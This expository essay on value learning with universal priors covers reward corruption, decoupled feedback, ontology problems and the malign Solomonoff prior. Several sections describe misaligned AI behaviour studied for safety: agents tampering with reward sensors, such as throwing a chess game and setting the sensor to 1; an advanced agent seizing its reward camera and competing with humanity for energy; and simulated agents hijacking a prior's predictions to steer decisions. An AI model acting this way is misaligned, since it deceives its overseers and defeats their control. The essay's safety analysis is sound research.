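The average is less reassuring if corruption isn't random. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the shower and the boat race, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, because a false high reading attracts an agent that seeks high readings. In one of their simulations, a small grid had a goal worth 0.9 and a corrupt tile that read 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended up averaging an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. Quantilisation, which here meant picking at random among the states with high readings, earned more true reward.

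### Judging one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check the sensor's reading in the shower against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about states it is not in. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

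Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, it observes both rewards from each state and gets (0, 1) both times. If the true rewards were anything else, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can be certain that they are (0, 1).

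Under the general theorem, the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can reach every state and can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. For example, if at most two states are corrupt, observing a state's reward from five different states is enough, because at least three of the observations must be correct and a majority vote gives the right answer.

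Under these conditions, the value learner's average regret per step falls to zero, and here full support does matter. Suppose the agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in some world. Since it gives that world positive weight, its expected regret would grow in proportion to time. But the regret of a simple policy that first learns the rewards and then pursues them grows more slowly than that in every world. The agent minimises expected regret, so its expected regret can't exceed that policy's, which contradicts the assumption. The argument would fail if the agent gave the true world no weight.

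The guarantee puts only a loose limit on how long learning takes. The proof allows for an agent that moves at random, and bounds its learning time by $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. With $D=5$, four actions and ten states, the bound is about 21 billion steps, though an agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer.

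Some kinds of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. A supervisor can give careful evaluations in the laboratory. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions are informative mainly about states they could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which a robot in a certain room always sees a person trying to stay there. Two explanations predict these observations equally well: the person likes the room, or the robot's camera misreads actions in that room and the person is trying to leave. A robot whose prior favours working cameras over faulty ones will stay in the room, even if the person wants to be somewhere else. They add that this example is more contrived than the ones with a reward sensor, so robots that learn from behaviour may be less vulnerable.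 They recommend combining several kinds of feedback.

Majority votes correct only errors that depend on where the agent is when it gets the feedback. If everyone wrongly believes that a mouldy room is clean, a robot that asks about the room in five different places will hear the same wrong answer each time.

The designers also have to supply the limit $q$. Everitt and colleagues note that without one, the agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A universal prior contains no such limit, but it does make many separate faults unlikely. If each faulty camera takes 10 bits to describe, five unrelated faults take 50 bits, so the agent almost rules them out. But a single rule such as "every camera shows the opposite of the truth" might take only 10 bits. Cross-checking therefore protects an agent with a universal prior against independent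 faults much better than against a fault with a common cause. To rule out a common cause, the designers would have to narrow the set of observation models.

### Agents that can change their own evidence

In these results, the corruption in each state is fixed, but a capable agent might be able to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a reward function is usually a program running on a computer, so an agent that seeks reward may have an incentive to alter the program or its output. The agent may also have an incentive to influence the feedback people give.

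Everitt and Hutter show that a value learner can have an incentive to alter its sensor, even though it is designed to learn its true objective. In their example, a chess-playing agent is unsure whether its designers want it to win or lose. Losing has utility −1 under the first utility function, which has prior probability 2/3, and utility 1 under the second, which has prior probability 1/3. A neutral outcome has utility 0 under both. Unless the agent alters its sensor, its reward will equal the true utility of the outcome.

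The designers want the agent to win, and it considers this the more likely possibility, so it should avoid losing. Instead it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only under the second utility function, so the agent will then be certain that losing was right. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0.

If a value learner takes every reading $r$ at face value, it keeps only the utility functions that assign the outcome a utility of $r$. The outcome's expected utility is then also $r$, so the learner makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

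Everitt and Hutter's remedy, value reinforcement learning, is to restrict what the agent may do. The agent has two ways to predict its reward in any state. One uses its model of the world, including its sensor, and gives a probability $B(r\mid s)$. The other uses only its weights on the utility functions and gives

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

where $C(u)$ is the weight on utility function $u$. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to.

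In the chess example, the utility functions predict that a loss will bring a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent sets its sensor to 1, its model of the world predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. The predictions disagree, so the rule forbids the plan. If the agent leaves the sensor alone, they agree, and losing is worth

$$\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$$

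which is less than the 0 it gets from a neutral outcome, so the agent doesn't lose on purpose. The designers never have to list which actions count as tampering.

The rule works because it keeps the agent's expected weights after feedback equal to its weights before. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing the milk should change your beliefs about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Altering the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

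They also tried the rule in a toy model with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the restricted agent to choose only states with a working sensor. This result confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about realistic agents, since the agent acted only once and knew exactly which state each action would lead to.

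### Can two universal priors agree?

The restricted agent needs a prior over utility functions that matches its model of the world wherever the sensor works. In the experiment, the agent worked out such a prior from two trusted states, where the sensor was known to work. Each trusted state gives one equation for each possible reward, so with seven rewards and ten utility functions, the agent needed at least two. A universal prior contains infinitely many utility functions, so no finite number of trusted states would determine all their weights.

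Everitt and Hutter leave open whether a Solomonoff-style prior over environments can be made consistent with one over utility functions, though they suggest the two might be close enough. This is far from obvious, because the environment prior assigns weight to short programs in which a sensor is stuck, and no utility function corresponds to these programs.

This problem doesn't arise in later work on AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter need no prior over utility functions because the utility function in their work is known. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as having a universal prior over both environments and reward functions, but AIXI has no separate beliefs about what the reward ought to be that its predictions could contradict.

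In the chess example, the two predictions would only have to match approximately. Suppose the rule allows a difference of up to $\varepsilon$ in each probability. The agent could then raise the chance of a reward of 1 after a loss from 1/3 to $1/3+\varepsilon$, which raises the value of losing from $-1/3$ to $-1/3+2\varepsilon$. It would lose on purpose only if $\varepsilon$ were more than 1/6. When rewards have a limited range, a small mismatch creates only a small incentive to tamper, though this could still change a close decision.

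### Evidence that is balanced but useless

Even an exact match between the two predictions doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn from its rewards. The chess agent could replace its sensor with a die that gives a reward of 1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. The predictions would match, so the rule would allow it, but the agent would learn nothing. Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to prefer a working sensor, since better information leads to better decisions later. Their proof covers only a single action, so it doesn't establish this.

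*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* distinguishes two properties that help explain the gap. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't shift the expected result. It is uninfluenceable if they can only reveal the result, not affect it, which the paper likens to Bayesian updating. Suppose the sandwich drone flips a coin instead of asking its owner where to deliver, and treats the coin as the answer. This isn't rigging, because it favours neither address on average, but it does influence the result, because the coin now decides it. The paper also mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a password. It is rewarded when the user enters the right one, so it has an incentive to give the password away.

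An uninfluenceable learner needs an observation model that includes tampering. If a drone would send the same message from its owner's phone whatever the owner wanted, and its model includes this fact, it learns nothing about the owner's wishes from the message. Everitt and Hutter think a design of this kind would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear that specifying how every action affects the sensors will be too hard. A universal prior over observation models would include a correct one, but by the no-free-lunch theorem, feedback alone isn't always enough to identify it.

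An agent can also judge its plans by its current reward function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this current-RF optimization in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, and describe how it avoids tampering with the reward function. If the current function rewards winning at chess, the agent gains nothing by changing it to reward losing. But this approach can also remove the incentive to learn, as it did for the drone that never asked where to deliver. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent whose objective changes at every step would try to avoid learning, and might remove its own ability to learn.

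### Would a capable agent tamper with its reward?

A universal prior also contains utility functions that assign value to the sensor reading itself. Everitt and Hutter note that every observed reward fits such a function, whether or not the sensor works, so no reward counts against it. They suggest that these functions may have too little prior weight to matter. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a hypothesis of this kind would matter a great deal for a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

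The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents its argument through a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In the past, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it concludes that the reward depends on what the camera sees. It then tries to ensure that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or interfering people, so the agent ends up competing with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

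In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion. The agent can think of hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can. It plans rationally and understands the value of information. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly favoring the box hypothesis. It gives up little by testing the hypotheses. It has some available way to take control of its reward. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win a contest with the people trying to stop it.

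A universal prior bears directly on the assumption about the agent's initial preference. The prior gives some weight to the camera hypothesis, and the agent's decision to test it depends on how much. Suppose the agent will act for a million steps, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of a thousandth, which is a handicap of about 10 bits. If the hypothesis is true, controlling the camera would gain 0.2 per step. Testing costs 10 units of reward in total. The expected gain is

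$$0.001\times0.2\times1{,}000{,}000=200$$

so the agent runs the test. With a handicap of 30 bits, the expected gain would be only about 0.0002 and the agent wouldn't bother. Cohen makes the same point in an online comment, that an agent with a long horizon would probably try tampering "just in case" even if it considered the intended goal quite a bit more plausible.

The handicap depends on the task. For an agent that only plays chess, the hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is very short, while the alternative has to describe a planet with a computer that evaluates chess games. Cohen expects such an agent never to consider tampering. An agent that does useful work in the world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so a hypothesis that refers to its own camera needs few extra bits.

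Designers might try to lengthen the camera hypothesis by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. But a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, would fit the new data too. Cohen thinks enough such measures might create a large bias against tampering, and would like researchers to find out whether that is feasible.

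Shortening the agent's horizon also helps. If the agent in the example cared only about the next 100 steps, the expected gain from testing would be 0.02, far less than it would lose by testing. But an agent with a one-hour horizon might break the clock so that the hour never ends. Cohen's more cautious design seals the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards, and the agent cares only about rewards that arrive before the door opens.

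A value learner may not be able to tell whether the box or the camera shows what matters by covering the camera with the piece of paper. A broad enough prior also contains the hypothesis that the box shows what matters and that a covered camera gives false readings. This predicts the test result as well as the camera hypothesis does, so the test doesn't change the odds between them. Treating reward as evidence is therefore an advantage if the prior favours the right hypothesis. Cohen argues that agents that learn from human behaviour face much the same problem. Such an agent might conclude that people acted in order to get human-like actions recorded on its machine, and take over the machine to keep the recordings coming. Cohen accepts that this hypothesis may be less plausible to the agent from the start.

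Critics object that agents trained with rewards need not want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Training favours behaviour that led to reward in the past, but that need not produce a reward optimizer. *Hear This Idea*'s hosts compare training to breeding the best-performing dog from each litter, which makes the dogs better at the task without any dog learning about the selection.

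Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to learn what counts as success while doing them. It must therefore treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations. For example, a program that plays one new video game after another has to pay attention to the score. The hosts also point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through real cases, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train on imagined situations.

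Turner's objection is a good reason not to assume that every trained system seeks reward. But a note added to the essay in 2023 limits the objection to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning from a model of the world. The objection doesn't apply to an agent with a universal prior, because such an agent plans by comparing explicit hypotheses about its objective.

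*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also finds it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its reward if it had the means. The agent would probably have no opportunity during training, but it might later work out that a particular mechanism had produced all its past rewards. It could then switch to the camera hypothesis without ever having run a test. How easily it switches depends on how many more bits it needs to describe the camera than the box, which depends on the language it uses to describe the world.

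## Do the programming language and the ontology decide what is learned?

A universal prior measures the length of programs in a particular language, that of the reference machine, and the designers have to choose one. The usual argument that the choice hardly matters is the invariance theorem. For two universal machines $A$ and $B$,

$$K_A(x)\le K_B(x)+K_A(B)$$

where $K_A(x)$ and $K_B(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for $x$ on each machine, and $K_A(B)$ is the length of the shortest translator that lets $A$ run programs written for $B$. To prove it, put the translator in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $B$. The result is a program for $x$ on $A$. The same translator works for every $x$, so switching machines never lengthens the shortest program by more than a fixed number of bits. As *Law without law* (2017) explains, algorithmic information theory uses inequalities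 of this kind to justify picking any universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

The fixed number can be very large, though. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin flips. A second machine prints that string if its program is "0". If the program starts with "1", it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine can imitate the first with one extra bit, but the first needs about a million extra bits to imitate the second. The ordinary machine gives the string a prior probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the second machine gives it more than 1/2.

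For long-run prediction, even a million bits is tolerable. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only finitely many errors, however long the sequence runs. But a bound of a million errors guarantees nothing to an agent that has to make an important decision after a thousand observations. For outcomes that feedback never covers, such as night-time coffee for the drinks robot, the agent's opinion still comes from the prior, which depends on the language.

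### A garden in two languages

Suppose a robot looks after the plants on a balcony, and its owner rates the results. Every plant so far has been either alive and green or dead and brown, so a utility function that counts living plants fits the ratings as well as one that counts green plants.

In language A, the built-in terms come from biology, so "alive" takes 5 bits and "green" needs a 25-bit definition. In language B, they come from the robot's camera, so the lengths are reversed. The rest of each function takes 10 bits in both languages.

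| | Living plants are good | Green plants are good | Odds after all the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 15 bits | 35 bits | A million to 1 for living |
| Language B | 35 bits | 15 bits | A million to 1 for green |

So far, the robot has predicted every rating equally well with either language. It can now replace the plants with plastic ones, which are always green. Real plants would be alive and green 90% of the time, so they are worth 0.9 under either function. Plastic plants are worth 0 under the first function and 1 under the second. With language A, the robot values plastic plants at about 0.000001 and keeps the real ones. With language B, it values plastic plants at almost 1 and throws the real ones away.

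Neither language is contrived, and each function's length differs by only 20 bits from one language to the other. But switching languages can lengthen one function by 20 bits and shorten the other by 20, so it can shift the odds between the two functions by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. The owner could overcome the 20-bit disadvantage by answering a few questions about plastic plants, but the robot with language B is too confident in its view to ask them.

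### Priors that keep an agent from learning

The situation is worse for AIXI, which has to act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. Solomonoff's predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict those results, but may never learn what other actions would have led to.

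One of their bad priors makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions, provided it has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. If there are two possible actions, the reference machine reads $m$ random bits before the rest of its program and uses each bit to decide whether to swap the actions at the corresponding step. Since every pattern of swaps is equally likely, both actions always have the same expected results, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. A similar construction works for any larger finite number of actions.

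Their "dogmatic" prior is more worrying because it can make AIXI follow almost any routine. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary universal prior $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

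This still gives some weight to every environment, so it counts as universal. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation changes the odds between them and the agent keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\nu$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it is 99% sure that leaving the routine means endless punishment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so leaving is worth at most 0.0099 on average. The agent therefore stays with any routine it expects to earn more than 0.01.

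In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI follows the routine even though it gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them right. When judged by a suitable prior, even "do nothing" comes arbitrarily close to the best possible policy.

Leike and Hutter note that this problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners generally. Adding a rule that makes the agent explore can help, and one such agent approaches the best possible average performance with any reference machine. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet that standard by entering a trap, where rewards are low and no available action would do better.

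A dogmatic prior over objectives could trap a value learner in a similar way. For example, a utility function might agree with the true one as long as the robot sticks to its routine, but assign 0 to every history in which it does anything else. The robot's own experience would never count against this function, but people can tell a value learner about actions it hasn't tried. Suppose the dogmatic function starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour, and each answer people give is right 90% of the time. Three independent answers that a change of routine would be fine favour the true function by 729 to 1, which leaves it ahead by about 7 to 1. That is enough to get the robot out of its routine, provided it gets feedback about actions it isn't taking.

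### Is there a natural machine?

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural. A precise test for naturalness would let designers exclude these machines. Müller tried to find one, based on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. Müller's coin-flip machine fits that idea well, because an ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate it.

Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. Each bit it reads can change which machine it behaves like on the remaining input, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was, and a weighted average over all the machines would give a prior that didn't depend on choosing any one of them.

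No stable pattern exists. Müller constructs an infinite series of universal machines in which the $i$-th turns into the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$ after $i$ random bits. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of moving along the series forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can make it settle, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that every similar attempt will fail because the outputs of any natural-looking set of machines can be renamed by a fixed computable rule. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as easily as before, so the test gives no reason to prefer the original names. For example, a physicist describing a box of gas might list the particles' positions first or their velocities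 first. The two formats give the same state different strings, and so possibly different complexities.

A more modest test would accept any machine that needs only a short translator to and from some agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The test also might not exclude their dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the routine and $\varepsilon$, and a routine such as "do nothing" takes very few bits. The test is useful in that it would certainly exclude Müller's coin-flip machine, but it would accept both languages in the garden example.

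### Convergence or computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing out that universal priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, because each gives positive weight to everything that any other does. They answer the charge that nobody can compute these priors by noting that a computer can approximate them.

The two replies conflict, because approximations need not come to agree. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a simple form of Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument, which shows why. For any computable predictor, a program can output at each step the bit that the predictor rated less likely, like the person who always does whatever the agent rated less likely. The result is a computable pattern that the predictor never learns, and different predictors can miss different patterns.

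For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and another gives half its weight to that hypothesis and half to "every bit is 0". On an endless run of zeros, the second predictor's probability that the next bit is 0 approaches 1, while the first's stays at 1/2, so more data increases their disagreement. This leaves defenders of universal priors with a dilemma, because the exact priors converge but no machine can use them, while the versions a machine can use may disagree forever.

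One answer is that the agent's real prior is the exact one, and an approximation is only a tool for calculating. But it is unclear what it would mean for a physical machine to have a prior that it can't represent or act on. Another answer is to allow only approximations that agree about what is possible. They would then converge, but they would all miss some of the same computable patterns, so the prior would no longer be universal. These difficulties are consistent with the view that every prior expresses somebody's assumptions.

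Sterkenburg considers a more promising defence, which doesn't assume that the world is computable. The methods people can use are computable, so it would be enough for a predictor to do nearly as well as any of them, whatever the data. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors achieves this. But Putnam's argument applies again, because the mixture isn't computable and so isn't one of the methods people can use. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid the problem by weakening the requirement to something that a program can approximate from below, but Sterkenburg concludes that the attempt fails. Even the exact predictors agree only with probability 1, and for any two of them there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

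Universal priors are still useful as a theoretical ideal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an agent with a Solomonoff prior as a possible gold standard for settings with many agents. Leike and Hutter think AIXI may still be a gold standard too, but only relative to a choice of machine. For value learning, I think the dispute about convergence matters less than it seems, because no convergence theorem for predictions would settle the disagreement between the two versions of the garden robot. They agreed about every rating they would receive but disagreed about plastic plants, which nobody had rated.

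### What should a utility function take as input?

Müller's example of the gas shows that choosing a language is partly choosing how to describe the world. A utility function must also be defined over some description of the world. The simplest option is the agent's own observations, whose format stays the same however much the agent learns. AIXI works this way, since its reward is part of what it observes.

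People mostly care about the world, not about the images a robot's camera records. If utility depends only on those images, a photograph of a healthy garden held in front of the lens is as good as the garden itself. The robot's actions help to tell these cases apart, because a robot that has just put up a photograph has reason to expect the same image whatever happens to the plants.

Bill Hibbard proposed a way to use this information in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, and the utility function then applies to that model. In the notation of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the model after history $h_m$ is $q_m=\lambda(h_m)$, and a fixed procedure turns $q_m$ into a utility function. For the garden robot, this procedure might search the model for objects that match a description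 of plants, then check whether they are alive. A photograph would no longer help, because the robot's model would contain both the photograph and the dying plants behind it.

The designers have to write this procedure before they know what the model will look like, so they must make assumptions about the environment. Mistakes in the model become mistakes in the utility function. If the robot's model classifies mould as a kind of plant, the robot will look after the mould. Hibbard therefore recommends that the agent keep updating both the model and the utility function as it gathers more data and computing power.

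Hibbard also argued that an agent of this kind has no reason to fool its own sensors. Everitt and Hutter reply that this depends on the utility function. The state of the world includes the state of the reward sensor, so a utility function over world states can assign value to a high reading, and an agent with that function would tamper with the sensor.

### When the agent's model changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines what happens when an agent replaces the model that its goal refers to. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. The agent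 now predicts better, but its goal refers to something that its model no longer contains. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc's solution translates each new state into old ones. If $U$ is a utility function on the old states and $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, the utility of a new state is the average of $U$ over that distribution. To find $\phi$, the method looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It also checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings.

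De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the right-hand end of the old corridor to that of the new one almost perfectly, so the agent's goal is still to stand there. The new middle position corresponded about equally to the old second and third positions.

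If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old third position, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth position and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable compromise, but whether it is right depends on why someone wanted the agent there. If the third position was next to a light switch, the agent needs to know where the switch is in the longer corridor, and the map doesn't include that.

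De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also matches states by how they behave and how they appear to the agent's sensors, but people sometimes care about differences that barely affect either, such as whether a painting is the original or a perfect copy.

### Pointing to things inside a learned model

Finding the parts of a learned model that correspond to the things people care about is known as ontology identification. A universal prior over both models and utility functions might seem to solve it, because the designers would no longer have to guess the agent's ontology in advance. The prior weight of a model $M$ and a utility function $U$ together is roughly

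$$P(M,U)\;\propto\;2^{-K(M)}\times 2^{-K(U\mid M)}$$

where $K(U\mid M)$ is the number of bits it takes to write the utility function once the model is available. If the model has a part that tracks whether plants are alive, a short program can point to it. For every computable model, the prior also includes all the computable ways to point to something inside it, so it doesn't exclude the right one.

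The agent picks its model mainly by how well it predicts, and the model it picks affects which utility functions are short. Suppose the garden robot considers two models. One describes pots, plants and people. The other describes surfaces and how they reflect light. The second takes 1,000 more bits to write, but predicts each camera image one bit better. In the first model, it takes 5 bits to point to living plants and 25 to point to green ones, and in the second these numbers are reversed.

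At first the robot strongly favours the model with plants in it, so it thinks its owner probably wants living plants. After 1,000 images the two models are equally probable, and after 2,000 the second is $2^{1{,}000}$ times as probable as the first. The robot now puts the odds at a million to one that its owner wants green plants, though it has received only better information about light and no new feedback about what the owner wants. A language with a short word for "alive" wouldn't have prevented this if the extra images still favoured a model in which living plants are hard to find.

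The robot could keep its old concept by storing the first model inside the second, with a map between them like de Blanc's. The prior allows this, but the old model and the map both take bits to specify, so this utility function would start with less weight than one that points directly to green surfaces. Feedback that separates the two concepts would help the robot learn which one to point to, however it describes the world. For example, the owner could rate some dead plants with green leaves and some living ones that have turned red in autumn.

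A universal prior therefore solves the representation part of the problem, since it always includes the right combination of model and utility function. Whether the agent learns that combination still depends on the feedback and on the relative lengths of the pointers. The search also becomes harder as models include more of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, including the agent itself and any other agents, so a utility function about people would have to pick them out from everything else the program computes.

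## Could hypotheses that contain scheming agents take over a universal prior?

A program that computes a whole universe may also compute living things inside it, some of which may become intelligent enough to care what the program outputs. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could end up controlling the predictions of a universal prior, which may therefore be "malign". An agent that used this prior to learn what people want might instead learn what the simulated beings want.

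### Agents inside a short program

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) starts from the fact that some very short programs simulate rich universes. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Intelligent life may well evolve in some universes this simple. The universal prior weights programs only by length, so a program loses no weight by running for as long as evolution needs.

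Some of these beings may discover that their own physics is simple. They could then infer that universal priors elsewhere give a good deal of weight to programs that simulate their universe. Each of those programs needs a rule for reading bits out of the universe, such as "report whether this cell is alive every thousand steps". The beings can't see which rule a program uses, but they can work out which rules are short and take control of the places those rules read.

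In Xu's example, the prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could choose its output by moving iron. That rule is too long to have much weight in the prior, so anyone who wanted influence would look for places that are easier to specify.

To gain anything from this, the agents must find someone who is using a universal prior to make an important decision. They search by simulating other universes, then copy the data that person has seen into the places they control. The program that contains them now predicts the data perfectly, so it gains weight over programs that predict less well. When the decision comes, the agents output whatever false prediction would lead to the choice they favour.

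Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because nobody has to write the switch into the program. The program consists of the laws of a universe, a starting state and a reading rule, and the agents in that universe think of the plan to switch themselves.

The shortest program is sometimes a roundabout one, so a hypothesis that makes its predictions by way of another universe could still be short. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to type one command that runs ordinary Python, followed by the ordinary program in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, nearly every short program would bypass them.

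### Counting the bits

Suppose a value learner has to predict the ratings that a person types. A direct model simulates our universe and reads what this person types. Its length is about

$$\ell_{\text{direct}}=u+c$$

where $u$ is the number of bits for the laws and starting state of our universe, and $c$ is the number needed to find the keyboard and turn its movements into data. A malign hypothesis, which predicts well because it contains agents who predict well, has an effective length of about

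$$\ell_{\text{malign}}=u'+r+a+s$$

Here $u'$ is the number of bits for the agents' universe and $r$ the number for the reading rule. If only a fraction $q$ of such universes contain agents who try to control the output and succeed, that adds $a=-\log_2 q$ bits. If those agents spread their effort over many decisions and give this one a fraction $f$ of it, that adds another $s=-\log_2 f$ bits. As long as the two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the odds in favour of the malign one are $2^{\ell_{\text{direct}}-\ell_{\text{malign}}}$ to 1.

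For example, the observable universe has a volume of about $4\times10^{80}$ cubic metres, so picking out the cubic metre that contains the keyboard takes about 268 bits. Picking out the second when the data start, from the $4\times10^{17}$ since the Big Bang, takes about 59 more. Suppose that turning key presses into data takes another 173 bits, which makes $c$ 500 bits, and that specifying the laws and starting state of either universe takes 400 bits. The table compares the direct model with two guesses about the agents.

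| Bits needed for | Direct model | Malign hypothesis, first guess | Malign hypothesis, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Finding and reading the data | 500 | 50 | 150 |
| Agents who try and succeed | none | 20 | 100 |
| Choosing this decision among others | none | 40 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 510 | 950 |

Under the first guess, the malign hypothesis is 390 bits shorter than the direct model, so the prior gives it about $10^{117}$ times as much weight. Under the second, it is 50 bits longer, so the direct model gets about $10^{15}$ times as much weight.

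Nobody knows the real value of any entry in this table. Physicists don't have a complete theory of our own universe, and the length of such a theory would depend on the reference machine. People also don't know how many bits it takes to specify a universe where intelligence evolves, how often its inhabitants would care about other universes, or how many decisions they would want to influence. Xu estimates that a universe with such agents, together with its reading rule, takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. Both sides rely on argument and rough estimates because nobody can run a universal prior to test whether a malign hypothesis would take it over.

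The main reason to expect a low total bit count for the agents is that they can choose their targets. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that makes the agents' own universe especially simple. Ignoring all the others saves the agents 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves 10 more. The direct model can't save bits this way, and needs all the bits it takes to pick out one keyboard from everything else in its universe.

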